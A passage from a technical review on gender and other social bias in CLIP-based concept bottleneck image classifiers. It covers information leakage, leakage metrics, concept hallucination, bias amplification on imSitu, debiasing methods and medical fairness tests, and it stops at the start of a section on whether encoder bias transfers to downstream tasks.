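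Smaller vocabularies lose some of the embedding. *VLG-CBM* (2024) analyses a concept layer with random weights, whose "concepts" therefore mean nothing. The expected error in imitating a given linear classifier falls linearly with the number of concepts k, and reaches zero when k equals the embedding's dimension d. With a 512-dimensional embedding, 128 random concepts would remove a quarter of that error and 370 would remove about 72%. But concepts chosen by people aren't random directions, and a classifier can recover gender from far fewer than 512 scores if a few of the concepts, such as "beard" and "lipstick", lie close to the gender direction.

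This shows only that the information is available to the head. Related phrases have similar text embeddings, so some directions of x barely affect the scores, and recovering them takes large weights, which the training penalty discourages. Still, the availability of this information makes it less surprising that the concept layer of Tong and colleagues, made up mostly of gender-neutral phrases, reduced bias amplification only from 8.68% to 8.19%. They suspect that information leakage kept the reduction small.

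### Random strings as concepts

Tapli and colleagues tested how much the concepts' names matter. They trained classifiers on ImageNet100 with three vocabularies: phrases GPT-3 wrote for the classes, terms from Wikipedia's article on Roman law, and 2,500 random strings of letters such as "yeoxs". As in label-free models, a linear layer estimated the scores of an image-text model (SAIL) from the features of an image network (ResNet-50), and a linear head predicted the class.

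The choice of vocabulary made almost no difference to accuracy. It exceeded 85% even with the random strings or the Roman law terms, while a linear classifier trained directly on the ResNet features reached 91.3%. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. If the concept layer multiplies the features f(x) by a matrix W_c and the head multiplies the result by W_f, the model computes W_f W_c f(x), where W_f W_c is itself a single matrix. When the concepts change, W_c changes, and training finds a new W_f that gives nearly the same product.

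They write that such a model ignores its concept layer. More exactly, the head does use the concept scores, but as a re-encoding of the image features, so the concept names explain little. Gender-neutral names are therefore no evidence that the classifier is gender-neutral. Even the scores for a vocabulary of random strings, which doesn't mention gender, can carry as much gender information as the scores for any other vocabulary.

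To fix this, Tapli and colleagues added a ReLU, a non-linear step that sets negative values to zero, inside the concept layer so that the two matrices no longer merge into one. Replacing relevant concepts with random strings then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, which shows that the vocabulary had started to matter. But the model with random strings still classified roughly 60% of the pictures correctly, compared with 1% for random guessing, so a lot of information still got through.

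The non-linear step also does not remove score shifts, which remain even in an accurate copy of the scores. The ReLU lowered accuracy with relevant concepts from 88.0% to 82.3%. To recover some of that accuracy, the researchers trained the head to imitate a linear classifier that uses all the image features, which raised accuracy to 85.6%. This could make leakage worse, because if the linear classifier uses gender, the imitation training further pushes the head to reconstruct it. Tapli and colleagues did not test any of this on gender, but they say models trained this way need further checks for leakage.

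They also propose checking the vocabulary before training. The check takes the 100 highest concept scores for each picture and computes their entropy, which is low if a few concepts stand out and high if all score about the same. With SAIL, relevant concepts had clearly lower entropy than Roman law terms on ImageNet100, at 3.66 against 4.50. With CLIP, the values were 4.479 and 4.480, and on photographs of birds the Roman law terms had slightly lower entropy than the real bird attributes. The check is therefore of little use for CLIP's scores, which most of these classifiers use.

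### Sparse heads and short vocabularies

A sparse head can't apply the full inverse formula, which generally gives every concept some weight. A label-free model has about thirty nonzero weights per class, which rules out most of the combinations that thousands would allow. But thirty well-chosen scores can still reveal gender. If the average of each score differed between women and men by half a standard deviation, and the scores otherwise varied independently, their sum would correctly identify gender for about 91% of people.

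Sparsity makes a head easier to inspect, but it can also prevent the head from correcting a bias. In the three-concept example, a head limited to one concept can't combine s₁ and s₂ to cancel their shifts, so the best it can do is use s₂ or s₃, which leaves a gender effect of 0.1.

Short vocabularies restrict what reaches the head but lower accuracy. Debole and colleagues gave several models the same 112 expert-defined attributes for CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. LaBo, which uses CLIP's scores directly, reached an F1 of only 0.27. The original LaBo paper reported 81% accuracy on the same dataset with at least 2,000 concepts. Debole and colleagues attribute the poor result to LaBo's lack of an image network trained on birds. But the original LaBo had none either, so the smaller vocabulary seems a more likely cause, perhaps together with a different version of CLIP.

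### Measuring leakage

Researchers have devised several tests for leakage, most of which compare a concept layer's outputs with the true concept labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses one that resembles the experiment with random strings. It shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels occur as often as before and in the same combinations, but they are now unrelated to the images. If the retrained model still classifies well, its concept layer must be passing on something other than the concepts. A second test replaces the model's own concept values with the true ones, which makes the model less accurate if it relied on extra information in its own values.

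*Measuring What Matters* (2026) computes leakage, which is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the class than its true value does. Ideally this is zero. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 and a probabilistic variant 0.108. A third design, ECBM, scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to predict the class.

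These tests check for leaked information about the class, so they can miss leaked information about gender if gender doesn't help with the task on the test data. That information can still matter when someone retrains the head for another task. A test for social bias has to replace the class with gender. Debole and colleagues did this, although they were studying the quality of concepts in general.

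They trained five models to predict the gender label in CelebA from the other 39 attributes, which include "bald", "smiling" and "heavy makeup" as well as those mentioned above. To measure leakage, they sorted the attributes by how strongly their true values correlate with gender, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to k, where k is the number of attributes, they trained two linear classifiers to predict gender from the first ℓ attributes. One used the model's concept values and the other used the true labels. The gap is the difference in F1:

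gap(ℓ) = F1_model(ℓ) − F1_true(ℓ)

LEAK averages the positive gaps and divides by the largest average possible:

LEAK = [ (1/k) Σ max(gap(ℓ), 0) ] / [ 1 − (1/k) Σ F1_true(ℓ) ]

Suppose there are three attributes, and the true labels give F1 scores of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.95 as the attributes are added one at a time, while the model's values give 0.70, 0.80 and 0.97. The gaps are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.02, which average 0.173. The largest possible average is 0.35, so LEAK is about 0.50. Nearly all of it comes from the weakly related attributes rather than from the full set.

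| Model | Source of its concept values | F1 for gender | Concept accuracy (AUC) | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck model | Network trained on human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| LaBo | CLIP's scores, used directly | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Label-free concept bottleneck model | Linear layer trained to copy CLIP's scores | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| VLG-CBM | Layer trained on the output of an object detector | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
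| Baseline | Network trained on a chatbot's yes-or-no answers | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

Leakage can account for at most a few points of the label-free model's F1 of 0.99. The standard model, trained on human labels for the same attributes, already reaches 0.95, because beards, make-up and neckties are excellent proxies. (The human labels themselves give a lower F1 than the values from any of the models.) Some of the remaining difference may come from the image network, since the label-free model used CLIP, which is stronger than the standard model's ResNet-18.

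The LEAK values show that attributes with little connection to gender also carry information about it. In the standard model, "big lips" and "bald" contributed the most to LEAK. Removing the obviously gendered concepts from such a model would leave much of the gender information in place. The model trained on human labels had almost the same LEAK as LaBo, so this leakage isn't peculiar to CLIP.

A high LEAK value can be misleading. In a test on simulated data, Debole and colleagues found values near zero for random or noisy concepts, as they should be. But when they only mixed the true concepts with one another, which adds no information about the label, LEAK was between 0.58 and 0.60. A high value can therefore mean only that information from some concepts has mixed into others. Another problem is that the CelebA labels are yes-or-no, whereas a model's values are graded. A graded value for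 "bald" can distinguish thinning hair from a full head of hair, and thinning hair is a clue to gender. LEAK counts this information as leakage, though it arguably belongs to the concept. The simulation couldn't reveal this problem because its true concepts were also graded.

There is particular reason to be cautious about the baseline's 0.99. The prompt template of Debole and colleagues gave the chatbot the image's class before the question about the concept. If they kept that line for CelebA, the prompt included the person's gender when the chatbot answered whether there was a moustache, and so leaked gender into the training labels.

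The concept accuracies are also odd. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a picture with the concept scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, so the label-free model's 0.41 would mean that its scores are worse than guessing. The 2025 preprint and the 2026 journal version report the same values without an explanation. The values would make more sense as areas under a precision–recall curve, where guessing gives the concept's frequency, but both versions label them ROC areas. The comparison of CLIP's own annotations with the human ones is safer to rely on. On CelebA, it gave an average precision of 0.58 and an average recall of 0.65, which is poor agreement for attributes that people can see at a glance.

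CelebA is close to a worst case because the task is to predict gender, so training leads the head to use any gender information in the concept scores. An activity classifier uses gender only as far as it helps predict the activity.

### Concepts that are not in the picture

Concept scores often don't match the pictures, even where classification works well. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP's scores with expert labels. On CUB, a classifier built on the scores named the right species for 76% of the pictures, but only 24% of the concepts were right. On two easier datasets, class accuracy was above 90%, but concept accuracy was 59% and 49%.

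In its errors on birds, CLIP tended to attribute a bird's main colour to its other parts, so a mostly red bird also scored high for red on parts that weren't red. Because all the scores come from the same embedding, a prominent feature of the picture can affect the scores for everything else in it. A person at a stove is usually at least as prominent as the stove, so the person can affect the stove's score.

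Selvaraj and colleagues raised concept accuracy on CUB to 64% by training an extra layer with a small number of human concept labels. The training also pushes pictures of the same class towards similar concept scores and pictures of different classes apart. This helps classification, but it also favours scores that carry class information beyond the concepts themselves, so the method could reduce concept errors while increasing this leakage.

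Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the term concept hallucination for scores that reflect a concept's context rather than its presence. They picked a concept that belongs to one class, such as a part of an animal, and compared three sets of pictures: the class with the part visible, the same class with the part out of view, and another class that lacks the part. The table gives CLIP's average scores for the concept, multiplied by 100.

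| Dataset | Same class, concept visible | Same class, concept not visible | Other class | How often the set without the concept scored higher than the set with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (monuments) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB (birds) | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The class of the picture changed the score by 1.4 to 4.5 points, while the visibility of the concept changed it by less than 0.2. On birds, the score was no better than chance at separating pictures that showed the part from those that didn't. The comparison is somewhat biased against CLIP, because pictures with a part out of view are more often close-ups, which tend to score higher. Even so, the context had by far the larger effect. When the misleading context is the person, or something that appears more often with one gender, hallucination shifts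 the score.

Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a correction called CHILI, which splits a score into a part from the object and a part from its context. As with the gender gap in the previous section, CHILI writes the score as a sum of contributions, here one for each attention head and image patch. A filter removes isolated spikes, which tend to hold information about the whole picture. The researchers then compare each attention head's map of contributions with human outlines of the concept in a set of sample pictures. The better the two overlap, the larger the share w of that head's contribution that CHILI assigns to the object. It assigns the remaining 1 − w to context. The concept layer keeps only the object part, and CLIP needs no retraining.

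The correction slightly improved how well the scores separate pictures with a concept from pictures of the same class without it. The AUC rose from 0.550 to 0.587 on monuments, from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet and from 0.485 to 0.533 on birds. Classifiers built on the corrected scores lost less than one point of accuracy on each dataset. The method requires outlines of the concepts, assumes that each attention head has one role, and does not account for the effects of earlier layers on later ones.

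Kazmierczak and colleagues did not test the method on differences between women and men. Its design suggests that it would remove only part of a score shift, because the share w applies to an attention head's whole map, including the patches that show the person. A head that usually locates stoves keeps most of its contribution to the score, including any part that comes from the face of a woman at a counter.

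## Gender bias measured in a concept bottleneck classifier, and attempts to reduce it

Tong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether biased concept scores lead to biased decisions. They measured gender bias in a finished concept bottleneck model (CBM), using 20,792 pictures of people labelled male or female. The pictures cover 200 imSitu activities, with about 104 pictures per activity. Men appear in 51.9% of the pictures overall, but individual activities are less balanced. The more common gender in an activity accounts for 61.54% of its pictures on average, weighted by the number of pictures.

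They compared three classifiers built on the same CLIP encoder, ViT-B/16. The first is CLIP's zero-shot classifier. The second, the dense classifier, is a fully connected layer trained on CLIP's image embeddings. The third is the CBM, whose sparse head takes CLIP's concept scores as input. If replacing the embedding with concept scores makes a classifier fairer, the CBM should show clearly less bias than the dense classifier.

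### Bias amplification, step by step

The measure, from *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), compares how well one can guess a person's gender from a model's predictions with how well one can guess it from the true labels.

The calculation starts with dataset leakage. One trains a small classifier f, called the attacker, that receives only the true label Y of a picture and guesses the gender g. Dataset leakage is the share of held-out pictures for which the guess is right:

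λ_D = (number of pictures with f(Y) = g) / (number of pictures)

When each picture has one label, the attacker's best strategy is to guess the more common gender for each activity, so dataset leakage in this version of imSitu is close to 61.54%. This kind of leakage is unrelated to information leakage in concept scores.

Model leakage, λ_M, is the same share when a new attacker receives the model's predictions instead of the true labels. Subtracting one from the other would flatter inaccurate models, because random mistakes mix up the labels and so hide gender. Wang and colleagues therefore corrupt the true labels at random until they match the labels' quality to the model's, measured by its F1 score a, and compute the leakage of the corrupted labels, λ_D(a). Bias amplification is

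Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a)

Suppose that 100 pictures show frying, with 60 women and 40 men, and 100 show repairing, with 40 women and 60 men. Guessing "woman" for frying and "man" for repairing is right for 120 of the 200 people, so dataset leakage is 60%. A classifier that labels the activity correctly in 80% of the pictures makes 40 mistakes. If the mistakes are random, the pictures it labels "frying" show 56 women and 44 men, and leakage falls to 56%. If it instead labels 20 frying men "repairing" and 20 repairing women "frying", its "frying" pictures show 80 women and 20 men, and leakage is 80%. The second classifier is as accurate as the first but has a bias amplification of 80 − 56 = 24 points.

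The measure shows whether a model's mistakes correlate with gender, but not why. Wang and colleagues give the example of children, who appear with women more often than with men and also appear in pictures of cooking. A model that treats a child as a sign of cooking will label more women as cooking, even if it never uses the women's appearance. A score shift and a correctly scored proxy concept, such as "child", can therefore produce the same amplification.

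Values from the two papers aren't comparable because their attackers received different inputs. For an ordinary image network trained on imSitu, Wang and colleagues found a model leakage of 76.93% and an adjusted dataset leakage of 56.46%, which gives an amplification of 20.47 points. Their attacker received the network's graded outputs for all the activities, whereas the attacker of Tong and colleagues received only the predicted activity. Graded outputs can reveal gender even when the predicted activity doesn't, so they are likely to give much higher values. Predicted labels are arguably better for studying decisions, since both sides of the subtraction then use the same kind of input.

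### What the concept layer changed

| Classifier | Accuracy | Bias amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 30.74% | 7.12 |
| Dense layer on CLIP embeddings | 44.10% | 8.68 |
| CBM with a sparse head | 41.51% | 8.19 |

All three amplify bias. Wang and colleagues found that leakage from corrupted labels falls roughly linearly as the labels become less accurate, which allows a rough estimate of the size of the amplification. On that basis, labels as inaccurate as the CBM's but with random errors would reveal gender for about 55% of people. The CBM's predictions would reveal it for about 63%, slightly more than the true labels do, even though more than half of the predictions are wrong.

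The concept layer lowered amplification by 0.49 points, or 6%, and lowered accuracy by 2.59 points. Tong and colleagues average the measurements over five runs, but their tables give no margins of error. Averaging reduces the randomness from training and from corrupting the labels, but not from the choice of test pictures, if every run uses the same ones. If there were 4,000 test pictures and the two classifiers led to different gender guesses for 10% of them, the difference in leakage would have a standard error of about 0.5 points, as large as the gap itself. The result is compatible with either a small benefit or no benefit.

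Tong and colleagues blame information leakage, and one of their examples makes this plausible. For a picture of someone frying food, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction. The 307 smallest contributions added up to about as much as the eight largest. When the researchers kept only the 25 largest, few enough for a person to read, the prediction changed from "frying" to "cooking". The original prediction therefore depended on the many small contributions, most of which came from concepts with no obvious connection to frying. Such a collection of scores can preserve most of the image embedding, including gender, as the previous section explained.

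The amplification could also come from concept scores that correctly describe the surroundings. Wang and colleagues tested this on their own network by hiding people from it. Blacking out faces in imSitu lowered amplification only from 20.47 to 19.78 points. In COCO, where they could black out the exact outline of each person, it fell from 9.93 to 5.96, so more than half remained with no skin, hair or clothing visible, though the silhouettes still were. Even a concept layer that ignored the person would have this problem, because its concepts would still include kitchens, tools and children. No one has repeated the test with CLIP's scores, so it's unclear how much of the CBM's 8.19 points comes from scores that react to the person and how much from scores that correctly describe the scene.

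### How much comes from CLIP and how much from the labels

Tong and colleagues included the zero-shot classifier to separate CLIP's own bias from the bias that training adds. By this comparison, CLIP accounts for 7.12 of the CBM's 8.19 points (87%) and the skewed training labels for the other 1.07, but the inference is weak, mostly because the zero-shot classifier is much less accurate than the CBM.

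The corrected baseline accounts for accuracy, but only for random mistakes. A classifier that makes no mistakes has zero amplification, and the more mistakes it makes, the more opportunities there are for them to depend on gender. The zero-shot classifier is wrong about 69% of the pictures and the CBM about 58%. Per 100 mistakes, amplification is 10.3 points for the zero-shot classifier and 14.0 for the CBM. If the zero-shot classifier made the same kind of mistakes but only as many as the CBM, its amplification would be about 6.0 points, and CLIP's supposed share would fall to 73%.

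However, accuracy and amplification tended to fall together when Tong and colleagues made the CBM's head sparser, and also when Wang and colleagues added noise to their network's features. A trained classifier weakened to the zero-shot accuracy of 31% might therefore amplify bias by 7 points or less, which would mean that training had added nothing. Weakening the trained classifiers to that accuracy and measuring their amplification again would be an easy way to test this.

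Training replaces the weights that come from the text encoder with weights fitted to the labels, which can cancel some of CLIP's associations as well as add others. The best classifier in the paper uses the same encoder and has an amplification of 6.29 points, so 7.12 isn't the lowest amplification possible with CLIP.

Wang and colleagues tested the role of the labels directly by removing pictures until each imSitu activity had equal numbers of men and women. This reduced dataset leakage from 68.26% to 53.99%, close to chance, but a network trained on the balanced pictures still had an amplification of 21.63 points, compared with 20.47 before. Balancing also barely changed amplification in COCO (10.37 points, compared with 9.93). So skewed labels aren't necessary for amplification. But these networks weren't built on CLIP, the balanced imSitu set had 40% fewer pictures, and the attacker again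 received graded outputs, which could reveal gender without affecting any decision.

The two studies together make it likely that removing the skew from imSitu's labels would leave much of the CBM's bias in place. They don't measure how much of the bias comes from CLIP. Measuring that would require training the same head on skewed and on balanced labels, then comparing the predicted activities.

### Keeping only the highest scores

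If hundreds of small contributions carry gender, using fewer might reduce the bias. Tong and colleagues first tried this with 15 combinations of a stricter penalty on the head's weights and a higher cutoff for including concepts. With an average of 804 nonzero weights per class, the CBM was almost as accurate as the dense classifier, but with 31 its accuracy was only about 12%.

Tong and colleagues then tried a top-k filter, which keeps the k highest concept scores for each picture and sets the rest to zero. With a sparse head, the classifier must use the same few concepts for every picture when scoring a given class. With the filter, it can use different concepts for a picture of frying on a campfire and one of frying in a restaurant. Keeping 30 scores per picture gave an accuracy of 37.5%, three times that of the sparse head with about the same number of concepts. The top-k model they chose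 for their final comparison had 43.35% accuracy and 7.84 points of amplification, both better than the sparse CBM's results.

Like the concept layer, the filter needs no gender labels. It also makes the embedding harder for the head to reconstruct, since most of the scores are missing. However, gender can affect which scores reach the top k. If "a nurse" reaches the top 30 more often for women, its presence there is a clue to gender. The chosen model must keep far more than 30 scores per picture, since keeping 30 gave only 37.5% accuracy, so a person can't easily read them.

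Tong and colleagues also rounded the scores, grouping values within the same half standard deviation. This removes fine differences that could carry hidden information to the head. Rounding reduced bias a little when k was large and made no clear difference when k was small.

### Removing gendered concepts

Deleting concepts that stand in for gender seems simpler. To find them, Tong and colleagues trained the CBM to predict gender instead of activities and looked at which concepts had the largest weights. For men, these included "a necktie", "a football" and "a surgeon", but also "clay" and "a mat". For women, they included "a blouse", "a nurse" and "a midwife", but also "a goal" and "a mixer". They also asked a language model to rate the concepts by name alone, and it picked out 46 as the most biased.

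Deleting such concepts and retraining the head didn't reduce bias. The head evidently recovered gender from the remaining concepts, as in the three-concept example in the previous section.

Setting the unwanted scores to zero in the model without retraining worked slightly better, because the head couldn't adapt. Amplification fell by 0.5 points with the 50 concepts from the gender predictor and by 0.3 points with the language model's 46, while accuracy fell by about 0.6 points. These reductions in amplification are small enough to be noise. Zeroing may also shift the class scores for every picture, because it removes each concept's average contribution unless the scores already average zero. Replacing each score with its average would avoid this.

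Two studies of hair colour in CelebA suggest that removing concepts can help more when the vocabulary is small. Like Sarridis and colleagues, both measured accuracy for the combination of gender and hair colour that the classifier handled worst. Gender is a misleading clue here because few of the blond people are men. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, used a post-hoc CBM on CLIP with a few dozen concepts at most, and had a language model mark the ones that shouldn't matter.

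| Version | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 8.7% |
| Marked concepts removed | 19.9% | 6.5% |
| Removed, then retrained | 79.9% | 22.2% |
| Removed, then retrained with reweighted pictures | 73.9% | 53.3% |
| CBDebug (reweighted and altered pictures) | 68.7% | 51.3% |

Removing the concepts without retraining made the classifier perform very poorly, because it had relied heavily on them. Ordinary retraining restored its performance and somewhat improved results for the worst group, unlike in the activity classifier. This may be because the classifier had so few concepts that could substitute for gender. But on photographs of birds, where the background is the misleading clue, Enouen and Galhotra saw the same substitution as Tong and colleagues. After they removed concepts such as "beach" and "forest", the retrained head gave large weights to "water"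 and "bamboo".

Their method, CBDebug, uses the removed concepts to change the training data. It records each training picture's scores for those concepts, then makes a second copy of the data in which the class labels are shuffled, so that scores and labels are unrelated. A small classifier learns to tell the real pairs of scores and labels from the shuffled ones. If η is the probability it gives to "shuffled", the picture gets the weight

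u = η / (1 − η)

CBDebug gives low weights to pictures that fit the misleading pattern and high weights to exceptions. It also mixes images of the unwanted concepts into some of the low-weight pictures. Gender then becomes less useful for the head's predictions, whichever concepts carry it. This addresses the problem that made simple removal fail. CBDebug needs no gender labels, but it does need concepts that track gender. On hair colour, all of the improvement comes from the reweighting. Nobody has tried CBDebug on the activity classifier.

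In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) replaced the usual head with one that merges related concepts into a few groups and uses only positive weights. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 23.9% for the full model, 32.2% when they removed gendered concepts before training, and 37.8% when they removed them afterwards. The last figure has a standard deviation of 12 points across runs, so it is uncertain which removal works better. Group-DRO, a training method that focuses on the group with the largest error and requires gender labels, reached 47.2%, but its average accuracy was lower (85.5% against 92.4%).

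Worst-group accuracy and bias amplification measure different things, and the hair colour task has two classes and one strong misleading clue. These results show that removal can help a CBM, but not that it would work with 200 activities, where the clues to gender are weaker and more numerous.

### Training the head against an adversary

Adversarial training penalises gender information wherever the head finds it. During training, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict gender from the classifier's output. The classifier learns to name the activity while making the adversary's task harder:

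classifier's loss = classification loss − β · (adversary's loss)

The number β sets how much accuracy to give up to reduce gender information. Wang and colleagues introduced this method for image classifiers along with their measure, and Tong and colleagues applied it to the last layer of their models. The method requires a gender label for every training picture.

| Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Amplification before | Amplification after |
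|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense layer | 44.10% | 42.83% | 8.68 | 7.21 |
| Sparse CBM | 41.51% | 40.06% | 8.19 | 6.87 |
| Top-k CBM | 43.35% | 42.69% | 7.84 | 6.29 |

Tong and colleagues report that their best model, the top-k CBM with adversarial training, reduces bias by 28%. This is relative to the untreated dense layer, where the reduction is (8.68 − 6.29) / 8.68, or 27.5%. Relative to the same top-k CBM before adversarial training, the reduction is (7.84 − 6.29) / 7.84, or about 20%. Of the total drop of 2.39 points, replacing the dense layer with the top-k CBM accounts for 0.84 and adversarial training for 1.55.

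Someone who has gender labels could also train the dense layer against an adversary, so the fairest test of the concept layer compares the two treated models. The top-k CBM has 0.92 points less amplification than the treated dense layer, at almost the same accuracy. This is the best evidence in the paper that a concept layer can make a classifier fairer. But it comes from one dataset with two gender categories, the gap is less than a point, and the top-k filter may explain more of that gap than the concepts do. Applying a similar filter to CLIP's embedding, or to scores for random phrases, would show whether the concepts' meanings matter.

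The adversary lowered amplification by 1.32 to 1.55 points in all three models. Wang and colleagues reduced it much more on imSitu, from 20.47 to 6.63 points, while F1 fell by 2.26 points. They retrained the whole image network so that its features contained less gender information, whereas Tong and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and could only adjust the weights on its scores. The difference in measures may also contribute to the larger reduction, because an adversary can remove gender information from graded outputs without changing the predicted activity.

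A readable head should at least show what the adversary changed. For "frying", the contributions that grew most came from concepts closely tied to frying, and some that shrank, such as "a kitchen timer", fit "cooking" equally well. This looks like a sensible correction, but some of the large changes involved concepts unrelated to frying, so here too the concept names explain only part of what the head does.

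Lower amplification doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. Adversarial training can succeed by making the model's mistakes on women and men equally uninformative, while the model still recognises one group's activities less often. Tong and colleagues measured bias amplification rather than accuracy gaps because it concerns what a model has learned more than how often it is right, but someone deploying the classifier would want both measures.

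### Arranging the concepts by cause

In the models so far, every concept feeds directly into the decision. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, arrange the concepts in a graph instead, with arrows from causes to effects. Their model, C²BM, computes each concept that has causes in the graph as a weighted sum of them:

Vᵢ = θ₁V₁ + θ₂V₂ + …

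where V₁, V₂ and so on are the direct causes of Vᵢ. A network sets the weights θ separately for each image. The graph can come from experts, or from an algorithm that finds correlations in the data and a language model that decides which of them are causal.

To test fairness, the researchers invented a hiring decision for the people in CelebA. A biased manager considers attractive applicants "qualified", and whether an applicant "should be hired" depends on being "qualified" and on having a pointy nose, which the role supposedly requires. "Attractive" affects "should be hired" only through "qualified". They then fixed the value of "qualified" and measured how much switching "attractive" on or off still changed the hiring prediction.

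After the intervention, the remaining effect was 0.0% in C²BM. In an ordinary CBM with a linear head, it rose from 12.3% to 21.9%, because "attractive" has its own weight in the head and fixing another concept doesn't remove it. C²BM's result follows from its design, since no arrow connects the two concepts once "qualified" is fixed. This confirms that the model behaves as intended, but the test used an invented label and a known source of bias, so it provides little evidence of how often the intervention would work in practice. Someone also has to decide what value "qualified" should have.

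This result also does not establish that the hiring decision is fair, because De Felice and colleagues switched the concept "attractive", not the person's appearance in the picture. The weights θ still depend on the image, so appearance can influence the prediction without passing through any concept. On a medical dataset from which the researchers deleted some concepts, C²BM kept an accuracy of 70.8% while a linear CBM dropped to 56.0%, a difference they attribute to information that C²BM passes on directly from the input. Changing only the face in the picture would show whether attractiveness also influences the hiring prediction in this way.

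### Race, age and medical images

Few studies have tested finished CBMs for bias by race or age. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews more than 300 publications but covers CBMs only briefly, naming the choice of concepts and the leakage of protected attributes as risks. Most existing tests come from medicine, where a patient's sex, age or race can be a misleading clue to a diagnosis.

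Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, built an extreme version of this problem. In their training data, all the pictures with one diagnosis come from one group, such as men, and all those with the other diagnosis come from another, such as women. The test data reverses this pairing. A classifier that has learned to recognise sex instead of disease will do well on pictures with the original pairing and fail on those with the reversed pairing. The table gives accuracy on the reversed pairing. On the original pairing, all four classifiers scored between 83% and 95%.

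| Classifier | X-rays: sex | X-rays: age | X-rays: race | Skin: sex | Skin: age | Skin: colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on image features | 46.7 | 11.4 | 71.4 | 69.7 | 60.7 | 65.8 |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM | 45.6 | 10.8 | 71.4 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 66.5 |
| LaBo (CLIP's scores) | 51.3 | 14.4 | 69.2 | 69.3 | 61.0 | 78.9 |
| KnoBo | 78.6 | 38.8 | 79.0 | 79.7 | 67.7 | 75.8 |

The hybrid model's failure is unsurprising because part of it bypasses the concepts. LaBo, which here used a CLIP model adapted to medical images, is the better test of CLIP's scores. It did clearly better than the linear layer only for skin colour, and slightly worse for race. On X-rays with age as the clue, it classified 14% of the reversed pictures correctly, compared with 50% by chance, so it was mostly predicting age. These results agree with the small benefit that Tong and colleagues found on activities.

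KnoBo, the researchers' own CBM, was more robust. Its 150 concepts are questions drawn from medical literature, such as whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung. A separate detector, rather than CLIP, scores each concept. The detectors are trained on labels that a language model extracted from written descriptions of the images, which for X-rays are doctors' reports. Training also pulls each of the head's weights towards the sign, positive or negative, that a language model rated as medically sensible, so a concept that should count against a disease can't easily count in its favour.

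Yang and colleagues tested these two parts separately, using a score that averages results on the rigged datasets and on ordinary ones. Replacing the trained detectors with CLIP's scores lowered the score from 73.7 to 69.9 on X-rays and from 78.2 to 73.4 on skin images. Dropping the constraint on the weights lowered it to 71.7 and 78.1. The quality of the concept scores mattered more than the constraint, which suggests that better detectors could also help a classifier of everyday pictures. Even so, KnoBo classified only 38.8% of the reversed X-rays correctly when age was the clue.

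Trained concept detectors can learn bias from their labels. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) examined SkinCon, a set of skin photographs labelled by experts with clinical concepts. Within the same disease, the experts marked redness (erythema) far less often on dark skin than on light skin, with an odds ratio of 0.17. If they had marked it in half of the photographs of light skin, for example, this ratio would mean they marked it in about 15% of those of dark skin. A concept model trained on these labels, without any information about skin type, repeated the pattern on new photographs with an odds ratio of 0.25, which would mean about 20% instead of 15% in the same example.

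Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so the experts probably missed some of it, but Li and colleagues couldn't confirm this. Captions by other dermatologists provided too few usable cases and were based on the same photographs. Only 242 of the 2,217 pictures showed dark skin. The study also examines only the concepts, not whether the diagnoses differ.

The researchers then tried three standard methods for finding wrong labels, each relying on a model trained on those labels. A simple rule that used only the name of the disease found the possible omissions better (AUC 0.72) than any of the three (0.48 to 0.65). On dark skin, the three methods performed close to chance. If a model has learned to miss redness on dark skin, its predictions will match labels that omit it, so these methods have no disagreement to detect.

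## Whether bias in the encoder predicts bias in tasks built on it

Most people who build an image classifier download an encoder rather than train one, often choosing from dozens. Audits may show which encoders score "nurse" or "criminal" most unevenly across social groups, but this helps them choose only if bias in the encoder predicts bias in the finished classifier.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) studied language models after fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on data for a particular task. The bias transfer hypothesis, as they call it, is that stereotypes from pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on the task. A weaker version is that the pretrained model mostly determines the harm.

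Two studies from 2025 tested whether bias in CLIP carries over to systems built on it, and their results look contradictory. One found an average correlation of 0.83 between bias in the scores and bias in search results. The other built ten chatbots on ten CLIP encoders and computed 28 correlations between bias in the encoders and bias in the chatbots. None was statistically significant.

### From scores to search results

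The high correlation comes from *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, in which Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues used the Chicago Face Database. Its 597 people were too few, so they used an image generator to blend pairs of people of the same race and gender. They drew 1,000 portraits for each of six groups: Asian, Black and White men and women. For the text, they put each of about 20,000 English words, which people had rated for pleasantness, into neutral sentences such as "This is the word happy."

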